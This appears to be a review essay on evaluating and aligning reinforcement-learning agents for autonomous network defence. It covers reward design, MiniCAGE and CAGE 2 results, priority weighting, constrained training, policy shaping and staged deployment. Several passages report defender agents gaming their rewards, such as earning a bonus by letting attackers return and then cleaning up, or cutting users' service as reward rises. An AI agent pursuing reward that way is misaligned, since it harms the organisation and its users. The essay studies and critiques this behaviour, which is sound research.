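The main experiments used PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. In experiments that used DQN instead and made decoys available, the dense negative reward again did best when the defender moved first, with 0.77 compromised nodes across all network sizes, compared with 1.25 for the best sparse reward.

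Bates and colleagues call the random order of play the most realistic setting, and there average results on the largest network were poor under every reward. The positive-negative reward left an average of 18 of the 50 nodes compromised, and the dense rewards left 31 or 32, so even the best of the five rewards may not be good enough to deploy. Agents trained with the positive-negative reward also varied widely, and the best one left only 0.94 nodes compromised. The choice of algorithm can matter a great deal too. With the same reward and random order, DQN averaged 1.23 compromised nodes across all network sizes, compared with 4.50 for PPO.

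The evidence that sparse rewards make training more reliable is also mixed. In Yawning Titan, the spread between runs was 0.12 for both the sparse positive and the dense negative reward, and 0.31 for the complex dense reward. In MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with its known faults corrected, the spread was wider for the sparse positive reward (0.46) than for the standard reward (0.31). This measure of spread is open to question. To put different rewards on a common scale, Bates and colleagues subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, but they don't specify which runs these come from. If they come from the same 25 runs, the division removes much of the variation that the measure is meant to capture.

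The paper lists an average of 8.73 compromised nodes for the complex dense reward on a five-node network, so at least one of its figures must be wrong. The overall average of 6.21 would fit a value of about 1.65 instead, so the mistake probably doesn't affect the main comparison.

In a lay summary of the paper, Bates and colleagues go further, claiming that much current evaluation overstates what agents can do. Their experiments give good reason to suspect this, but the researchers trained all the agents themselves and did not rescore any published defender, so it is still unknown how much the published results would change.

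### A better average with a worse worst case

Bates and colleagues used MiniCAGE to compare sparse rewards with the standard CAGE 2 reward against the attacker that takes the shortest path to the operational server. The results depend heavily on the choice of measure. The figures are average counts per 100-step episode, except in the first two rows.

| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
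|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised nodes, average | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Compromised nodes, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Attacker's root access to the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Attacker's root access to enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Attacker's root access to user hosts | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Restores by the defender | 66.33 | 75.18 | 85.58 |

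The sparse positive reward has the best (lowest) average by a small margin, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.24 to 1.34, compared with 1.31 to 1.51 for the standard reward. But the sparse positive reward's worst-case figure is about 50% higher than the standard reward's, and the attacker disrupted the operational server about 28 times in 100 episodes, compared with three times under the standard reward. The positive-negative reward, which was the best in Yawning Titan, allowed about 256 disruptions in 100 episodes, although it explicitly penalises them.

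However, the sparse positive agents largely kept the attacker on user machines, while agents trained with the standard reward let it spend far more time on the enterprise hosts. Bates and colleagues consider the sparse positive policy better aligned with network security, because user machines have the fewest privileges. They suggest that further tuning might reduce the disruptions. They also suggest that the best way to protect the operational server, whatever else is lost, may be to sacrifice the enterprise hosts and keep the attacker there, which they think no real organisation could accept.

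The choice between the two agents depends on the organisation. A law firm with client files on its enterprise servers would probably choose the sparse positive agent. A factory might choose the other agent if the operational server runs the production line and a stoppage would ruin a batch. The ground truth score can't settle this choice because it weights every node equally.

Rescoring both groups with the CAGE 2 reward shows the same trade-off. The sparse positive agents have the better median, −0.97 per step against −1.09, but the worse mean, −1.37 against −0.99. They usually score slightly better, but an occasional disruption lowers their score by 10 points.

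The standard-reward agents in this comparison may also have been a weak baseline. Their mean of −0.99 per step is about −99 per episode. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, the best agent trained with the same reward lost only about 13 points per episode against the same kind of attacker. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the older agent trained for 10 million steps instead of 2.5 million, received an extra incentive to explore, and used the version of the gym that still had faults. Still, the gap is so wide that the MiniCAGE experiment is weak evidence of how a sparse reward would compare with a well-tuned dense one.

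### Checking behaviour

Two agents with similar scores can defend a network in very different ways, so Hicks and colleagues recommend looking at behaviour across the whole system. They want testers to check which hosts come under attack, how often and by what means, and where the defender acts most. Testers need a record of every action, its target and the true state of each machine, which a simulator can supply.

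Where an agent acts can show the effect of a badly set penalty. In MiniCAGE, agents trained with the standard reward used 57 of their 86 restores on enterprise hosts and only 16 on user hosts. The reward makes this likely because it penalises restoring a user host as much as leaving it compromised for ten steps. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward, which has no penalty for restoring hosts, used 63 of their 66 restores on user hosts.

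Testers should compare an agent's count of disruptive actions with what the organisation could tolerate, as well as with another agent's count. Bates and colleagues describe their sparse agents' use of restores as sparing. These agents made 66 restores in 100 steps, which is fewer than the agents trained with the standard reward made but still a lot. Spread evenly over the five user hosts, 63 restores would interrupt each user about 13 times per episode.

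To find assets that the agent neglects, a tester can take the organisation's own list of important systems, place the attacker on each one in turn, and record how long the attacker stays and whether the agent responds. Counting the agent's actions isn't enough, because an agent has no reason to touch a machine that nobody attacks. If the agent clears a file server within two steps but leaves the finance server compromised for the whole episode, either the reward omits the finance server or the agent can't detect the attack. The list has to come from the people who use the systems, because a list copied from the reward would have the same gaps.

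To find out whether service suffers as reward rises, the tester can save copies of the agent throughout training and test each one with the same attacks and simulated users. If the average reward improves from −200 to −50 while the share of successful user requests falls from 98% to 80%, the agent has been earning reward in ways that harm users, and someone should decide whether the extra security justifies the loss of service. This test requires a gym that simulates users.

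Some loss of service is acceptable when it helps contain an attack. Runs with no attacker help to show whether an agent serves the goal or only the reward, because any outage it causes in them has no benefit. They are also easy to add, and they would quickly reveal an agent that keeps isolating or restoring machines as a precaution.

Testers should change the attacker too. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, one agent lost about 13 points per episode against the shortest-path attacker it had trained with, but about 270 against the attacker that explores the network. This agent had learned one opponent's habits. That fault is different from reward hacking and needs a different remedy, probably more varied training. Bates and colleagues used only the shortest-path attacker in MiniCAGE, so the behaviour they found there might change against a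 different attacker.

### What explanations add

Behavioural counts show what an agent does but not why. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* examines whether its agents were defending the network or following an unintended objective. It hides one kind of information at a time and measures the loss of reward. For the agent trained against the exploring attacker, hiding which machines the attacker could access reduced the average reward from about −18 to −781. Hiding which machines the attacker had scanned reduced it only to about −45.

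They also used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output, and got the same ranking. They concluded that the agents had learned the goal of removing attackers from machines.

The evidence shows only that the agents depended on knowing where the attacker was. An agent exploiting a flawed reward would depend on the same information, because compromised machines lower its reward. The test also measured the damage in reward, so it could not reveal a mistake in the reward itself. Dependence on irrelevant information would have been more informative. For instance, if hiding the step number ruined an agent's performance, the agent might have learned to exploit the fixed length of the episode.

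*CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents a web tool that plots an agent's rewards and actions in CAGE 2 and lets the user step through any episode. For each step, it shows one diagram of the network as the agent perceived it and another of the network's true state.

That pairing can help a tester find the cause of a failure. If the attacker held a server and the agent's observation didn't show it, the problem lies in detection. If the observation did show it and the agent did nothing, the problem lies in the policy and perhaps in the reward. The action plots can also reveal an agent that repeats one action all day. But the tool works only after training has finished, and it doesn't plot service to users. Tholl and colleagues expect the tool to increase confidence in agents, but they report no study of whether it helps people judge agents more accurately.

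Some researchers use language models to explain an RL agent's behaviour. Tholl and colleagues warn that such an explanation is an inference about the agent, not a record of what happened. It may be fluent and plausible even when it is wrong. The same caution seems sensible when a language-model agent explains its own decisions. If it says it isolated a server because data was leaving the network, the tester can check the logs for that traffic. If the traffic isn't there, the explanation is wrong.

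*DeepXplain* (2026) notes that few researchers have applied explanation methods for RL to cyber defence, which leaves agents hard to validate. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises most existing methods because they explain decisions only afterwards and don't influence whether an action goes ahead. The paper's own method makes interpretability part of the training objective and uses it to decide which actions may run. This could make agents easier to follow, but if an agent has been trained to maximise its interpretability score, that score is no longer independent evidence about the agent.

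### Measures for agents without a reward

A language-model agent often has no reward to compare with the goal, and the buyer of a commercial product may not be able to inspect its workings. Testers can still measure what happens on the network. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) proposes a resilience score that combines how far the attacker gets, how much it harms mission-critical assets and how much disruption the defender causes, sampled throughout an attack instead of only at the end. The score requires no information about the agent's internal state, so the same score can apply to a script and a language model.

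They used it on two live test networks with seven attack sequences based on real intrusions. In one attack, the warning signs were too noisy for fixed rules. The rules alone lost all five tracked assets, while the same rules combined with a language model protected all five. The same team designed the defender and the score, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) presents a score in which the organisation sets weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and can vary them for each critical asset. This corrects the equal weighting in the ground truth score, but the organisation must again decide how much each property matters relative to the others. Reporting the components separately would let readers with different priorities reach different conclusions.

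Any of these measures can stop being an independent check once developers use it to select agents. If they train 25 agents and deploy the one with the best ground truth score, they have made that score a target as well, and part of that agent's lead may be luck. They should test the chosen agent again on new episodes and keep at least some measures out of both training and selection. The table lists a suggested starting set.

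| Organisational objective | Measure outside the reward | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Keep attackers out | Ground truth score, with the order of play varied | Reward improves but the score does not |
| Avoid rare disasters | Mean of the worst 5% of test episodes | The average improves while this figure worsens |
| Keep staff working | Share of user requests that succeed, with and without an attacker | The share falls as reward rises |
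| Protect the most important systems | Time the attacker controls each system on the organisation's own list | Long control with no response from the agent |
| Limit disruptive actions | Restores and isolations per confirmed intrusion | Frequent action on healthy machines |
| Protect confidential data | Amount of data the attacker copies out | Data leaves during intrusions that barely affect the reward |
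| Get a dependable agent from training | Spread of these results over at least 20 training runs | A good average that depends on a few lucky runs |

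## Can an organisation's priorities be built into an agent or changed later?

An organisation that finds its agent's behaviour doesn't match its goals can correct the reward and retrain the agent, or keep the trained agent and change how it chooses actions. Both options require someone to express the organisation's priorities as numbers first.

### Turning priorities into weights

Drawing on a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists, Hicks and colleagues advise designers to write down the business requirements, the assets to protect and the criteria for success before anyone builds a simulation. One of their sample requirements is that user data must have high availability, which people can understand but a training algorithm can't use.

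In a company with a web shop, a customer database and a server that checks logins, the people who run each service know best how much harm an outage would do, so they should rank the harms. A ranking isn't enough to set the agent's reward, because it doesn't show how much worse one harm is than another. If stolen customer records rank above a closed shop, a minute of theft might be as bad as ten minutes of closure or a thousand. They also have to answer questions such as how long they would close the shop to remove an intruder who had just reached the database. The designer should record each answer, who gave it and why, so that people can still tell a year later whether a weight was chosen deliberately or guessed.

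The reward formula also needs terms that can represent these answers. The standard CAGE 2 reward has no such terms, because it deducts the same 1 point for restoring any machine. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) defines the CAGE 2 defender's objective as a downtime penalty plus an intrusion penalty for every machine, and both penalties depend on which part of the network the machine is in.

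*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* separates the importance of a goal from the importance of a server to that goal. Its measure of harm, the resilience drop, is:

Resilience drop = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ Nⱼ × cost(i, j)

Here wᵢ is the weight of goal i (confidentiality, integrity or availability), and the three weights add up to 1. Nⱼ is the number of successful attacks on server j, and cost(i, j) is the damage that one such attack does to goal i. The paper's example is a payroll system with a login server, a database and a web server. Mujtaba and colleagues reuse the formula and count an attack on the login server against all three goals, one on the database against confidentiality and availability, and one on the web server against integrity and availability. If every cost is 1, a single successful attack does this much harm:

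| Server attacked | Equal weights | Availability weighted 0.8, the others 0.1 | Confidentiality weighted 0.6, the others 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login server | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Database | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Web server | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Changing the weights given to an organisation's priorities can change how a defender is rated, even if nothing on the network changes. In one simulated attack in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a trained defender let the attacker disrupt the web server 126 times. The same episode was rated worse when availability had a weight of 0.8, but better when the login server counted double, because the defender had protected that server well.

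To find out whether a new weight would change the agent's behaviour, the designer has to train agents with different weights and compare them, because rescoring an old episode doesn't show this. O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues did this in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024), using an enlarged CAGE 2 network with nine user hosts and six enterprise servers. They trained 11 agents, shifting the weight from network defence to user access in steps of 0.1. Each agent took about four hours to train.

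The effect of changing the access weight was uneven. Agents with a weight of 0 to 0.2 performed similarly. Between 0.3 and 0.6, users gained a lot of access with little loss of security. Above 0.6, security got much worse and users gained almost no further access. A manager who raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 might conclude that the setting had no effect, and then seriously weaken security by raising it from 0.6 to 0.8.

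### What a weighted sum hides

Two agents can both score −100, one because it let an intruder in and the other because it kept staff from working. The total doesn't show which harm occurred, and adjusting it later can't recover that information.

A weighted sum can also rule out a good compromise. Suppose training could produce three agents, with security and access scores of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Whatever the weights, one of the extreme agents has a weighted average of at least 5, while the balanced agent has 4. Training on a weighted sum would never favour the balanced agent, though many organisations would choose it.

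Chebyshev weighting is an alternative that scores an agent by its largest weighted shortfall from the best possible result on any one goal. With equal weights, the balanced agent falls short by 6 on each goal and the extreme agents by 10 on one, so the method ranks the balanced agent first. When O'Driscoll and colleagues tried it, some agents did slightly better than before, but more of them clustered at the extremes. The ordinary weighted sum had apparently missed little of value on this network.

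Designers can avoid the problem by reporting each goal separately and letting the organisation choose among the results. The agents worth considering form a Pareto front, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one goal without doing worse on another. The results that O'Driscoll and colleagues list for their 11 agents include these three:

| Agent | Network defence (0 is best) | User access (higher is better) |
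|---|---|---|
| Best for defence | −687 | 2,360 |
| In between | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| Best for access | −4,577 | 5,498 |

Compared with the best defender, the middle agent gives users twice the access for a loss of about 470 points of defence. Moving from it to the third agent adds only 14% more access and roughly quadruples the defence loss. A manager can discuss this table without understanding weights. The table also shows that two of the 11 agents were wasted effort, because each did worse on both goals than another agent in the list.

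An organisation could keep several such agents and switch between them. O'Driscoll and colleagues swapped one agent for another halfway through an episode, and the defence changed accordingly. But the number of agents to train grows quickly with the number of goals. The researchers also spent 48 hours training a single network that took the desired result for each goal as an input, but it gave much the same results whatever they requested. They suspect the method couldn't distinguish good actions from lucky outcomes because the environment was so random.

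Separate goals still need good measures. The user-access score in this experiment is the number of ports a simulated user can reach on a randomly chosen machine. The defender can open ports by starting services, so it could raise this score by starting services that nobody needs.

### Adding a bonus to the training reward

The simplest way to build in a neglected priority is to pay the agent for serving it. Mujtaba and colleagues add a bonus to the ordinary reward:

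r = r(CAGE) + λ × r(align)

The designer picks a goal, such as confidentiality, and rescales the ordinary reward by its average and standard deviation. At each step, the agent also receives a bonus of λ × r(align), where r(align) is 1 if its action improves the goal and 0 if it doesn't. With λ = 3, one protective action adds as much reward as a three-standard-deviation increase in the ordinary reward. Training then proceeds as usual. If the organisation later prefers availability, it has to define a new bonus and train a new agent.

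The bonus can create a new opportunity for reward hacking. Under the scoring rule, restoring a critical server after an attack counts as an improvement, while a server that nobody has attacked scores 0. An agent might therefore earn more by letting the attacker return and cleaning up each time than by keeping the attacker out. The published scores are not enough to tell whether any of the trained agents did this.

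In preference-based training, people's judgements replace the hand-written bonus. A model learns to predict how highly a person would rate an action, and the agent receives that prediction as an extra reward. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula like the one above, with the predicted rating in place of r(align). Experienced analysts may find it easier to say which of two responses they prefer than to put a number on an hour of downtime. Someone still has to choose the multiplier, though, and the paper is not about cyber defence. Mujtaba and colleagues leave learning from human feedback to future research.

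A language model can also propose the reward values. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), when a model was asked for a "proactive" defender, it assigned a high reward to placing decoys. This saves the designer work, but the model can't account for what an hour without the login server costs a particular company unless someone supplies the figure.

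### Setting a limit during training

Some priorities are easier to state as limits than as penalties. A SOC manager may not know how many points to deduct for a needless restore, but may be sure that more than ten in a shift would be unacceptable. Constrained training maximises reward while keeping the expected amount of some harm below a set limit.

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) applied this method to CAGE 4, where five agents defend a network together for 500 steps. In each episode, the team may make at most 50 restores, 10 restores without a visible alert and 20 firewall rule changes. Silva describes these limits as test values that a real organisation would replace with its own.

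During training, the algorithm turns each limit into a price and keeps adjusting it. It maximises:

L = J − Σₖ λₖ (Cₖ − Bₖ)

Here J is the expected reward, Cₖ is the average amount of harm k per episode, and Bₖ is the limit the manager chooses for that harm. The algorithm searches for a penalty λₖ that enforces the limit. After each batch of episodes, it changes λₖ by 0.01 × (Cₖ − Bₖ), but never lets it fall below 0. Suppose the limit is 50 restores per episode, the penalty starts at 0, and the agents average 355 restores, about what one of Silva's unconstrained teams did. The penalty rises by 0.01 × (355 − 50), or about 3 points per restore. If the agents then cut back to 30 restores, the penalty falls by 0.2.

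All the agents that Silva trained without limits exceeded the limit on restores in every test episode. The simplest constrained version exceeded it in 0.3% of episodes and averaged 15.5 restores. This version also had a fallback for when it used up a limit, so the improvement can't be attributed to training alone. The low average suggests that training accounted for much of it, unless the stricter limit on restores without an alert triggered the fallback first.

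A more elaborate version averaged 48.2 restores per episode, just under the limit of 50, but exceeded 50 in 13.8% of episodes because the limit applied only to the average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a designer can also limit the probability of a harm or restrict what happens in each state. An organisation that cares about every shift needs one of these stricter limits, or one enforced outside the agent.

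Silva's counts also measure disruption only indirectly. A restore counts as unsupported only if no machine in the agent's view shows an alert, so while one machine has an alert, the agent can restore a healthy one without using up the limit on unsupported restores. The total includes every decision to restore, but Rice and colleagues found that CAGE 4 discards orders to busy agents, so some of these restores may never have run. If all 355 restores had run at five steps each, the five agents would have spent 71% of their time restoring machines.

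An agent that did nothing would stay within all three limits, so an agent's compliance means little without its security results. Evidence from outside cyber defence suggests that compliance lowers performance. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of agents that act on camera-like images, a fixed penalty did not guarantee that harm would stay under the limit. Training with an adjustable penalty kept harm close to the limit but often produced the lowest reward of the methods tested.

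### Reweighting a trained agent

Policy shaping leaves the trained agent as it is and mixes its choices with those of another policy. At each step, the trained policy gives every possible action a probability. A separate alignment policy, which scores actions by how well they serve the chosen goal, gives each action a probability too. Mujtaba and colleagues combine them as follows:

π = (1 − α) π_RL + α π_align

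Here π_RL is the trained policy, π_align is the alignment policy, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the alignment policy's influence. Suppose an attacker has reached a database that the reward leaves out. The trained policy would restore it with probability 0.02, and the alignment policy with probability 0.60. With α = 0.5, the combined probability is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.31. An operator could change α during an incident without any training.

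A probability of 0.31 is a large improvement, but if the probabilities stayed the same, there would still be a 33% chance that the agent had not restored the database after three decisions. At α = 1, the chance would be about 6%. Under a mixed policy, the agent behaves as if it chose randomly between the two policies at every step.

The alignment policy needs no training, but it has settings of its own. It scores each action against the chosen goals, measures the distance d between that score and the best attainable one, and makes the action's probability proportional to e^(−d). The scale of the scores therefore has a large effect on how likely the policy is to choose the best action. With 178 possible actions, one of them perfect and the others all at distance 1, the perfect action has a probability of only 1.5%, which rises to 99% if the others are at distance 10. Anyone who adopts this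 method has to document the scale along with α.

With a fixed α, the agent spends effort on the critical servers even when nobody is attacking them. Mujtaba and colleagues therefore also tested an adaptive rule. The rule sets α to 1 if the agent observes that an attack has affected a server relevant to the chosen goal. Otherwise α is 0, and the trained policy acts alone.

### Three methods on the same network

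Mujtaba and colleagues compared the training bonus with both forms of policy shaping in an extended CAGE 2. They built networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 hosts, with three critical servers (login, database and web) in the smallest and 12 in the largest. They removed these servers from the reward, so the ordinary agent had no incentive to protect them. For each experiment, they trained five agents from different random seeds and tested each for 100 episodes.

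Their alignment score is the share of steps in which the agent chose an action that served the selected goal. They also measured the resilience drop, with a weight of 0.6 for confidentiality and 0.2 for each of the other goals. A drop of 1 would mean that at every step an attack succeeded against the server whose compromise does the most harm. The table shows the results with confidentiality as the chosen goal, against an attacker that wanders through the network looking for critical servers.

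| Defender | Alignment score, 16 hosts | Reward, 16 hosts | Resilience drop, 16 hosts | Alignment score, 61 hosts | Reward, 61 hosts | Resilience drop, 61 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0.00 | −3,199 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −9,248 | 0.63 |
| Trained on the reward alone | 0.00 | −588 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
| Training bonus, λ = 3 | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 | 0.06 | −4,028 | 0.35 |
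| Policy shaping, α = 0.5 | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 | 0.50 | −4,560 | 0.31 |
| Policy shaping, α = 1 | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 | 1.00 | −16,992 | 0.31 |
| Adaptive policy shaping | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 | 0.52 | −4,332 | 0.32 |

The agent trained on the reward alone earned the highest reward but protected the critical servers no better than a defender that only watched. On the small network, the training bonus worked best, with an average alignment score of 0.91 over the three goals. For confidentiality, it also reduced the resilience drop by more than half, with a modest loss of reward. Its average alignment score fell to 0.45 on a network of 46 hosts and 0.09 on one of 61.

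Full policy shaping (α = 1) kept the alignment score at 1.00 on every network, but the agent neglected everything else. Even on the small network, it earned less reward than the defender that only monitored. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 reduced reward by about 400 points and lowered the resilience drop from 0.61 to 0.29. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 reduced reward by a further 2,650 points but lowered the resilience drop only to 0.27.

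Adaptive shaping gained little over the even mix against this attacker. Mujtaba and colleagues give overall alignment scores of about 0.52 for adaptive shaping and 0.51 for the even mix, and in their detailed results for the small network the even mix scores the same or slightly higher. Adaptive shaping did better than the even mix in two other tests on that network. Against an attacker that ignored the critical servers, its reward was −731, almost the same as the ordinary agent's −729, while the even mix's was −804. Against an attacker that went straight for the servers that matter for confidentiality, its resilience drop was 0.17, smaller than the even mix's 0.28, though the training bonus's was smaller still at 0.01.

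### How much the comparison proves

Mujtaba and colleagues built the conflict between reward and priorities into the experiment, so the ordinary agent's alignment score of 0 doesn't show how often real rewards conflict with an organisation's priorities. The experiment is better evidence of how well each method corrects a known conflict.

The alignment score is a proxy that favours policy shaping, because the alignment policy chooses actions by how well they serve the goal and the score measures whether the chosen actions served it. A score of 1.00 at α = 1 is therefore close to automatic. The resilience drop is more informative, and by that measure the training bonus's failure looks less uniform. With confidentiality as the goal, the bonus had an alignment score of only 0.06 on the largest network, but its resilience drop of 0.35 was much closer to that of policy shaping than to the ordinary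 agent's 0.61. With availability as the goal, the bonus failed completely, with a resilience drop of 0.61 compared with 0.08 for adaptive shaping.

An agent can also get a perfect alignment score without reducing overall harm. When integrity was the goal on the largest network, full policy shaping scored 1.00 for alignment, but its resilience drop was 0.61, the same as the ordinary agent's. This is probably because the shaped agent protects the login and web servers and leaves the database exposed. With these weights, an attack on a database does twice as much harm as one on a web server.

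The resilience drop is also incomplete, because it counts only successful attacks. If the defender repeatedly takes the login server offline to clean it, staff can't log in, but the measure doesn't change. The good results for availability therefore don't show that users had better service.

Pursuing availability also greatly reduced the reward. On the largest network, the adaptive agent earned −17,074 with this goal, compared with −9,248 for monitoring alone. Full shaping earned −47,764. If that is the total for a 500-step episode, the loss is about 96 points a step, but the paper's reward formula can't deduct more than 72 a step, even if the attacker holds all 61 machines. The software must calculate the reward differently from the formula, so the exact size of these losses is uncertain.

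Mujtaba and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness in the adaptive rule: it reacts only after an attack has affected a critical server, and the agent learns of the damage one step later. That may be acceptable for a web server that can come back online, but the theft of records can't be undone. They suggest raising α at early signs of compromise instead, though such a rule would respond to more false alarms. Even the present rule would never switch on for an attack that the agent couldn't observe, and Emerson and colleagues found that the original CAGE 2 missed attacks on some hosts.

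The alignment policy alone scores 1 and the trained policy alone scores 0, so an alignment score of about 0.52 also suggests that the rule was active for roughly half of all steps. Against a persistent attacker, the adaptive agent was in effect another even mix of the two policies.

The bonus may have failed on large networks simply because Mujtaba and colleagues trained the agents too briefly or with too high a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the policy. They suspect instead that the bonus becomes too rare or too diluted to learn from as the number of machines and actions grows, but they did not test this. They trained for 500,000 steps on the small network and longer on the larger ones, while earlier CAGE 2 studies used 2.5 million or 10 million. Their learning rate was ten times that of *Ask the Expert* (2026), which trained CAGE 2 defenders with the same algorithm.

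Silva's results, from a different challenge built on the same simulator, CybORG, also show agents pursuing reward in ways a SOC would reject. However, they count against any general claim that priorities set during training fail on larger networks, because constrained training worked in CAGE 4, where the five agents' observations have room for up to 112 hosts. Meeting a limit on restores is easier than earning the bonus, because an agent can meet the limit by restoring less often, but to earn the bonus it must find and defend a few important servers among dozens.

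For a small network with stable priorities, the training bonus has the best results so far. Policy shaping makes more sense where priorities change faster than the organisation can retrain and retest an agent. A moderate α is a sensible starting point, but the right value has to come from tests on the organisation's own network. Mujtaba and colleagues' values are a poor guide because their text and figure are inconsistent about which attacker allows a higher setting. Policy shaping still requires a complete list of assets, because an alignment policy that omits the old finance server will neglect it at every value of α.

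## What must an agent pass before it runs on a live network?

An agent that does well in a cyber gym should be tested further before it acts on an organisation's own computers. A cautious organisation would make the tests more realistic in stages. It would move the agent from a simulation to real software on a test network, then give it live data without permission to act, and only then let it act on a few live machines. At each stage, someone other than the agent's developer should be able to stop it from going further.

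| Checkpoint | Evidence it should yield | Who may refuse passage | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Results over many attacks, networks and training runs, including the ground truth score | Testers who did not train the agent | Published proposals |
| Emulation with real software | Whether actions work, how long they take and what they disrupt | Engineers who run the real systems | Published proposals |
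| Shadow mode on live data | Analysts' verdicts on the actions the agent proposes | The manager of the SOC | Ordinary software practice |
| A small part of the live network | Outages, reversed actions and contained attacks, compared with a similar group of machines without the agent | Owners of the affected services | Ordinary software practice |
| Wider use | The same figures for each new group of machines | The executive responsible for the organisation's risk | Ordinary software practice |

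Software engineers often try a risky change on live data or on a few machines before releasing it to everyone, and the last three checkpoints apply the same practice to agents. The choice of who holds a veto is a suggestion.

Simulation takes less time and effort than realistic testing, so its main use is to reject weak agents early. Testers need to compare several defenders, because a mediocre agent can look excellent beside a bad one. In one comparison in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the attacker disrupted critical servers an average of 964 times per episode when the defender only monitored the network, and 837 times when it followed a simple rule for restoring machines. A standard RL agent reduced this to 99, but two other trained agents reduced it to 29 and 2. Lohn and colleagues also suggest using a variety of test environments, since developers who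 train an agent for one particular test can become overconfident.

### Why success in simulation may not carry over

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including the people who use and attack it. The modelling gap arises when designers turn the network into a task an RL agent can learn, with a list of numbers to observe, a set of actions, time steps and a reward. An agent trained on the live network with its real users and attackers would have no virtualisation gap, but it would still have a modelling gap.

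Simulated attackers are an important source of virtualisation errors. If they are simple, predictable or easy to notice, the agent learns a defence that may fail against a more careful attacker. Hicks and colleagues recommend attackers that vary their strategy or learn alongside the defender, and suggest language models as another source of varied attacks.

Participants in the workshop behind the framework complained of models with "magic" observations, which no real monitoring tool could supply. One example is a list of the machines an attacker controls, which Yawning Titan gives its defender. The opposite mistake is to give the agent only one or two bits per machine when a human analyst would have far more information.

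Standard RL also assumes the Markov property, which means what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an attacker copied an administrator's password an hour ago and then left the server. If the agent observes only current alerts, this server looks the same as an untouched one, although it is in much more danger. Designers can add past alerts to the observation, but every extra input makes learning harder and may give attackers another way to influence the agent.

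Errors in modelling time are easier to miss. For example, isolating a machine might take effect at once in the simulator but take 90 seconds on the real network. An agent that decides every 30 seconds would receive two or three more observations in which the attack continues. It may then shut the machine down as if the isolation had failed, when it only needed to wait.

Actions can also differ between simulation and a live network in what they require. A simulated restore always has a clean copy to restore from, whereas a real backup may be missing or infected. Hicks and colleagues want designers to remove actions that are impossible in the current situation and to make sure the agent can observe the effects of the actions it takes. The last part of the modelling gap is the reward. CAGE 2 makes a typical error by giving the same penalty for restoring a laptop as for restoring an operational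 server.

Emulation can expose many of these errors. Hicks and colleagues advise developers to check that the simulator's observations, actions, state changes and rewards match those from real software. They cite NASimEmu, which connects the same agent to a simulator or an emulator through a shared interface, and Cyberwheel, which builds its observations from existing detection tools. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (2024) presents Cyberwheel as a response to training environments that fall short on generalisation, explainability, scalability and transfer.

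The framework is a good guide to diagnosis, although it reflects the workshop participants' experience and doesn't measure how much each kind of error contributes to failures. If an agent does well in simulation and badly in emulation, testers can give it perfect information about the emulated network and run the attack again. A large improvement would suggest that the problem was in the observations. If nothing changed, testers could check the timing or the actions next.

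### What the British programme transferred

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD), which ran for four years until March 2025. The consultancy Frazer-Nash led the development of agents, and the defence company QinetiQ built test environments and evaluated the results. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, written shortly before the programme ended, reports that ARCD funded more than £20 million of research.

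QinetiQ (2025) describes a six-phase test process, which evaluators repeat as they learn more. They identify the main risks of using an agent, estimate them, and revise the estimates as evidence comes in. In the main demonstration, Frazer-Nash and two other companies trained the agents, and QinetiQ evaluated them independently. It tested them all in a simulator called PrimAITE, then tested the best one in PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment. Both environments represented a military communication network with two types of attacker, a range of users and four mission objectives.

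QinetiQ judged the agents by how well the missions went. It measured performance with no attack and no defence, the harm from attacks, and how well the agents recovered the network. It also checked whether they did harm when nobody was attacking and whether they coped with different scenarios.

An invented example shows why the test without an attacker matters. Suppose a mission depends on messages arriving on time. In quiet periods, 99% arrive on time without the agent and 97% with it, because it sometimes blocks legitimate traffic. Under attack, 70% arrive on time without the agent and 92% with it. The agent therefore lowers on-time delivery by 2 percentage points in quiet periods and raises it by 22 during attacks. If every message matters equally, the agent is worth running only if the network is under attack more than 2/(2 + 22) of the time, which is about 8%, or one month a year. On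 a network with two days of attacks a year, the agent would delay many more messages than it saved.

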